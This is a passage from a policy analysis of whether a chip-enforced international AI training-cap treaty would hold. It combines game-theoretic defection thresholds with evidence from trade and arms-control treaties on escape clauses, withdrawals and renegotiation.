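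- U(C) is the value of the agreement to each side while both keep to it. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, meaning a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war between great powers or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins the race, if no catastrophe occurs.

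A catastrophe is worth 0 to both sides, and so is losing the race. The first defector can therefore expect a payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Staying in the agreement is worth 1, so defection does not pay as long as:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as not defecting, and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. On those assumptions, a state would need at least a 74% chance of winning (1 / (1.5 × 0.9)) for defection to be worthwhile.

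Aarne and Petrie base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because the survey estimates allowed for international coordination and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war over AI.

The value of winning is less well supported, and the result is very sensitive to it. Aarne and Petrie estimate that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 to a state that valued resources in proportion to their amount. If the value is 3, the threshold falls to 0.37, so even odds of winning would be enough to make a state defect, without any head start.

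They also make an algebra mistake when they write that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's odds if P(doom) is above 1/U(W). If P(W|D) is 1, the best odds a defector could have, defection is worse than cooperation when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, so the correct condition is that P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W).

| Value of winning | Risk above which defection never pays (correct) | The same risk by the printed formula | Odds a defector needs if the risk is 10% |
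|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 83% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 74% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 28% |

The printed formula implies that a state that cared more about winning would be easier to deter, which is backwards. If winning is worth 4 and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, the agreement counts as stable under the formula. But a state with even odds of winning could expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it would defect. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 threshold, which follows from the correct inequality.

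Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that defeat by a rival is probably better than extinction, although both have a value of 0 in the model. If defeat were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68, because a failed attempt would be less bad.

The same inequality applies to joining. A state with an 80% chance of winning an open race could expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from the agreement, so it would stay out unless it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. Here, those concessions would have to make the agreement worth 8% more to the leader.

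The model describes secret cheating, but an announced withdrawal gives the other side time to prepare, which reduces the defector's head start. A state may also withdraw because it dislikes a particular rule, with no intention of racing. E's objection to the lower cap could be an example, and the model has no payoff for it.

### How the chips' response changes the odds

E's chance of winning after it leaves depends partly on what its chips do when their rules expire. Aarne and Petrie give no numbers for this, so the probabilities below are only illustrative. The risk of catastrophe is 10% throughout, and E leaves if the payoff is above 1.

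| What happens when E's rules expire | E's assumed chance of winning | Payoff if winning is worth 1.5 | Payoff if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's chips lock | 20% | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| E's chips revert to a baseline ruleset | 30% | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| E's chips unlock, and the others release theirs at once | 55% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| E's chips unlock, and the others stay under the cap for 60 more days | 80% | 1.08 | 1.44 |
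| E has secretly disabled its guarantee processors, and the others' chips lock | 95% | 1.28 | 1.71 |

The 60 days run from the expiry of version 1 on day 90 to the expiry of version 2 on day 150. In this illustration, unlocking is tolerable if everyone's chips unlock together, but not if E's chips are free while the others' are still capped.

Locking and the baseline both keep the agreement stable by a wide margin, so a treaty that used a baseline to spare E's hospitals would give up little deterrence. The choice between the two matters only if E values winning very highly. With these probabilities, the baseline stops deterring E when winning is worth more than 3.7, and locking stops deterring E when winning is worth more than 5.6.

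In the last row, the restrictions hold back only E's rivals, which is the risk of relying on either of them. Averaging this case with the others would be wrong, because E knows whether it has found a way. The other states do not know, and could refuse to join for fear that it has.

### Verification or enforcement

That fear is the main reason Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips. When the chips only provide evidence, a state that discovers cheating can start its own large training runs immediately. The cheater gains little time, so its chance of winning stays near 50%.

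When the chips enforce the rules, the rival's chips stay restricted even after it discovers the cheating. The cheater's lead then grows until the rival finds its own way around the guarantee processors or obtains a signed release.

Aarne and Petrie describe one case in which enforcement would be more stable than monitoring. If a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, by breaking the rules for a few hours, its rivals would have no time to respond to what they detected. Aarne and Petrie did not think this plausible in 2025. In Gan's model, rivals have several months to respond, though that time shrinks as computing power grows.

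A different weakness of a verification-based agreement is that every member keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, which Aarne and Petrie call a compute overhang. If the agreement collapsed, members could switch all of those chips at once to training methods it had banned, and the race would be sudden and dangerous. Chip-enforced rules would slow such a collapse, because most chips would stay restricted for a while.

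The danger of a sudden race also discourages states from starting one. If it raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, a defector would need a 95% chance of winning, instead of 74%, for defection to be worthwhile. But agreements can collapse by accident, for example after a false alarm. A race at even odds is worth 0.68 to each side with a 10% risk and 0.53 with a 30% risk, so each side loses about 0.33 from a collapse in the first case and 0.48 in the second. With these numbers, a verification-based agreement is the better choice only if it collapses less than about two-thirds as often as a chip-enforced one.

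Small violations need not end either kind of agreement. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state caught cheating could rebuild some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Rebuilding trust would be hard if inspectors had found a secret data center, because the other states would wonder how many more there were.

### Temporary escape at a price

Many trade agreements have escape clauses, a kind of opt-out that lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that these clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer lasting, provided that using them carries a penalty.

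Their model has two identical countries that repeatedly set trade barriers. Each gains if both keep barriers low, but each is tempted to raise its own. Domestic pressure for protection varies unpredictably and is sometimes so strong that a government has to give in. With an escape clause, the government raises its barriers for one period, accepts a penalty and then goes back to cooperating. The other country does not retaliate because it may need the clause itself one day.

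The clause's effect depends on the size of the penalty for using it. If the penalty is very low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock makes a government abandon the whole agreement. Over a long enough period, such a breakdown is practically certain. The two countries therefore do best with a moderate penalty negotiated at the start.

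The record of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, fits the prediction that governments use a way out less often when using it is more burdensome. Governments invoked GATT's escape clause, which required them to compensate the affected exporters or face retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. In the quarter century after 1970, they invoked the less burdensome rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) more than 2,000 times. Negotiators later made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years.

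By this reasoning, E's opt-out from the lower training cap is too lenient. E gives up nothing for it, so D would have every reason to ask for the same exemption. The treaty could require something in return, such as more frequent inspections or a duty to share any model trained above the lower cap.

Arms control treaties rarely contain temporary escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because domestic groups are less involved in arms control, so governments face fewer sudden demands to break the rules. AI is probably closer to trade in this respect, since large companies would lobby against the cap from the start.

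But a temporary escape from a training cap would have permanent effects. A tariff stops protecting an industry once the government removes it, but if E suspended its cap for a few weeks, it could train a model above the limit and keep it. E could promise to delete the model, but the other states could hardly verify that no copy remained. An escape clause would be safer for rules whose suspension has no lasting effects, such as a requirement to report how a data center is used.

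### Leaving and being heard

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organization can leave entirely or stay and complain. A credible threat to leave makes the others listen. If leaving is too easy, though, members may go without trying to change anything, and the organization loses its most demanding critics.

*Exiting Treaties* (Laurence Helfer, 2005) argues that a withdrawal clause protects a government if a treaty turns out badly, so the government may accept deeper commitments than it otherwise would. The clause also gives it more influence in later negotiations. But if leaving has few consequences, governments may leave whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, and other members will rely on the treaty less.

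Finke makes a similar case for AI. Governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other fields, so they will probably prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. They are also more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and a government that can leave openly has less reason to build a secret data center.

There is good evidence that states use the threat of leaving to bargain. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report that states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for mail between countries, but canceled the withdrawal after obtaining lower costs, especially relative to China. After President Trump threatened to leave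 NATO the same year, allied defense spending rose faster.

Both examples involve the most powerful member, whose departure would have hurt the others. E's threat to leave would be weaker if its chips locked when it left, because E would lose more than anyone else. Locking protects the agreement from opportunistic exits, but it also takes away the influence that Hirschman and Helfer expect members to gain from a right to leave. E would then depend on its vote, which did not help it against the lower cap.

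Leaving also has drawbacks that do not depend on hardware. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites research that found that states that leave treaties gain a reputation for inconsistency, and that other members then ratify fewer treaties with them for a time. It also cites a study that found that a country that leaves an economic organization is less likely to conclude a bilateral trade agreement the following year. Writing about their book on exits, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the prospect of such losses a "diffuse enforcement mechanism". These losses may matter little to a government that expects a decisive lead in AI.

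### Why lasting rules are harder to agree on

Chips that nobody can release from the rules might make states' promises more reliable, but they could also make states bargain harder over the terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states must first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce, because a state that cheats would lose more future cooperation. But a long-lasting agreement also makes small differences in the terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for a better deal.

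Fearon models the bargaining as a contest of endurance. Two governments prefer any agreement to none, but each wants its own version, and the contest ends when one gives in. In Fearon's example, each government values its preferred version 20% more than the other version, measured against having no agreement, and both discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome consistent with the model, they agree within a year about 63% of the time.

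The standard formula for such contests reproduces this figure. Each side gives in at a yearly rate equal to its loss from a year without agreement divided by the present value of getting the better terms. In the example, each side loses 5 from a year's delay, and the better terms are worth 1 a year forever, or 10 in present value. Each side therefore gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year. The combined rate is 1 a year, so the average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

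Fearon does not apply the formula to agreements that expire, but it can be used to estimate the effect of an expiry date. If the agreement expires after five years and the parties then bargain again, the better terms are worth only about 3.9, and the average wait falls to 4.7 months. If the agreement is permanent and the governments discount the future by only 5% a year, the better terms are worth 20 and the average wait is two years.

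Expiry dates have a drawback too, because the parties have to bargain again each time an agreement ends. Over 20 years, the five-year agreements would leave them without rules for about a year and a half in total, compared with one year for the permanent agreement. An AI treaty could avoid most of these gaps by letting a majority extend the current ruleset while negotiations continued.

For chips, this suggests that governments would argue longest over the parts that no update can change, such as a guaranteed baseline, public keys built into the circuits and any permanent national key. A training cap that comes up for renewal every few months would matter less to each side, because a government that accepts an unfavourable cap can soon renegotiate it.

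Fearon finds some support for his argument in the history of arms control. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections, neither side could monitor the other well, and negotiations were mostly for show. Once satellites made monitoring possible, the two sides bargained seriously over the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements of 1972. The main obstacle then was deciding who would give way on the number and type of weapons. If guarantee processors solved the problem of monitoring AI chips, governments might likewise struggle to agree on whose chips the cap restricts most.

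Deadlines do not always help negotiators reach agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came only in May 1967, shortly before the US negotiators' authority ran out. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators missed such deadlines three times. States whose chips were about to lock would face a firmer deadline, but they might still wait until the last week to sign.

Rosendorff and Milner reply to Fearon that escape clauses make the initial bargain less important. A government that can suspend a rule in hard times has less to fear from poor terms. It also does not know whether it or its partner will need the clause more, so it has less reason to fight over the details. They think renegotiating a whole agreement is a harder way to get the same flexibility. Their argument is a reason to prefer opt-outs to both permanent rules and full exits.

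### How often states leave, and whether others follow

Full exits from international organizations are rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations, and find no upward trend. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, but only a few are formal organizations of states.

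About half of departing states later return, according to the 2026 study, or 40% according to the 2024 one. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003, then left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave again on December 31, 2026. If E is about as likely to return as not, the other states have a reason to avoid irreversible steps, such as destroying its chips or releasing them for good.

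One exit does not usually lead to others. Exits tend to cluster when one country leaves several organizations or when a crisis affects many countries at once. Exits by powerful states are more likely to spread. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states followed by 2017 (Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia), but the organization survived.

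It is less clear whether strict enforcement drives members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no link between an organization's authority and withdrawals. Their 2024 paper cites one study with the same result and another that found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority, but none of the organizations in these studies could switch off its members' hardware.

The 2024 paper also tests whether withdrawals cause organizations to shut down. Of the 532 organizations in the data, 136 shut down without a successor. A withdrawal came before only 7% of those shutdowns. On average, a withdrawal did not significantly raise the risk of a shutdown in the following year, and neither did withdrawals by several states at once.

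By contrast, the estimate implies that the departure of a founding member made an organization about five times as likely to cease to exist the next year, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 times to almost 20. In some cases the departure was probably a symptom of the organization's decline. Founding members left the Warsaw Pact, for example, because the Cold War was ending.

Organizations that lost an economically powerful member seemed to survive longer. The estimated effect is so large that it implies almost no risk of death the following year. Statistical models of this kind usually produce such a result when a group contains no deaths, so the estimate is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The cases are more informative. Of 51 organizations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived, often because the remaining members made reforms or the departed state came back.

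These findings are only partly reassuring for an AI treaty. The United States and China would be both founders of the treaty and its most powerful members. The study also excludes two small organizations that ended because members left, since an organization of three ceases to exist by definition when it loses a member. A treaty among five states, or between two, would be in much the same position. An organization can also survive a departure that defeats its purpose. A postal union still works if one country leaves, but a cap on AI training may not work if the country that leaves can build the most advanced systems.

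Members of the International Whaling Commission have used both opt-outs and exits. A member that objects to a new rule within a set period is exempt from it. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling. The opt-out kept Norway in the commission and involved in its scientific work, but Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Canada left in 1982. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with an opt-out, in the form of a reservation to the ban. Japan, which had withdrawn its own objection in the 1980s, left in 2019 after trying for years to have the ban lifted.

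### Missiles, warheads and landmines

The stakes in three recent arms control cases were closer to those of an AI treaty. All three treaties relied on monitoring or reporting, so members could resume the banned activity as soon as they decided to.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and Russia denied it. On February 2, 2019, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations, and Russia did the same with its obligations that day. The treaty ended on August 2. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

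A treaty between two rivals ends if either one withdraws. The withdrawal clause did not cause the alleged violation, but it gave the United States a lawful way to respond. If jointly signed rules had controlled the missiles, the United States would have needed Russia's signature to release its own missiles. The United States also complained that the treaty did not cover China, whose missile forces had grown. An AI treaty could face the same complaint about countries outside it, because Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, other countries would catch up with the United States and China within a couple of years.

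Exits spread more slowly under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, but more than 30 other members stayed.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without either country withdrawing. It took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and was due to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments extended it for the full five years in 2021, two days before it would have expired.

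On February 21, 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. In effect, Russia opted out of verification. It stopped sharing data and did not allow inspections to resume, but it said it would respect the limits on warheads and launchers. The treaty had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. It then withheld much of its own data in response.

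In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no formal extension. Its end date had been public for five years, yet the two countries had not agreed on a replacement. This is some evidence against the idea that a fixed term will make states renegotiate in time. But relations had deteriorated so badly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that a permanent treaty might not have survived either.

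The 1997 landmine convention is the clearest recent case of states leaving a treaty in a cluster. It bans antipersonnel mines completely and allows no reservations, so members cannot opt out of any part. No state had left before 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on February 20, 2026.

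All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the convention. The defense ministers of four of them had announced their position in a joint statement in March 2025. A shared threat therefore explains the cluster of withdrawals better than imitation does. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, as did the great majority of the convention's 166 members.

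The five states remained parties to an older agreement that permits antipersonnel mines but restricts how states use them, for example by requiring them to mark and guard many minefields. This agreement worked somewhat like a baseline ruleset, since its looser limits still applied after the stricter ones had ended. Some effects of membership also lasted after the states withdrew. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines and would have to buy or make new ones.

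An opt-out for border defenses might have kept the five in the convention, but it would also have allowed mines where those states most wanted them. The other members would have had to decide whether a ban with exceptions and more members was better than a complete ban with fewer. The five states of the AI treaty would face the same choice over E and the lower cap.

Ukraine could not lawfully leave the landmine convention during the war, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. The drafters wanted to prevent states from leaving just when mines would be most useful to them. In July 2025, Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war. The text does not provide for this, and several members objected. The stricter exit rule did not keep Ukraine in compliance, much as Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts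 when escape is too burdensome and the pressure is severe. A similar clause in an AI treaty would restrain a government in a crisis only if its chips kept enforcing the rules after the government stopped accepting them.
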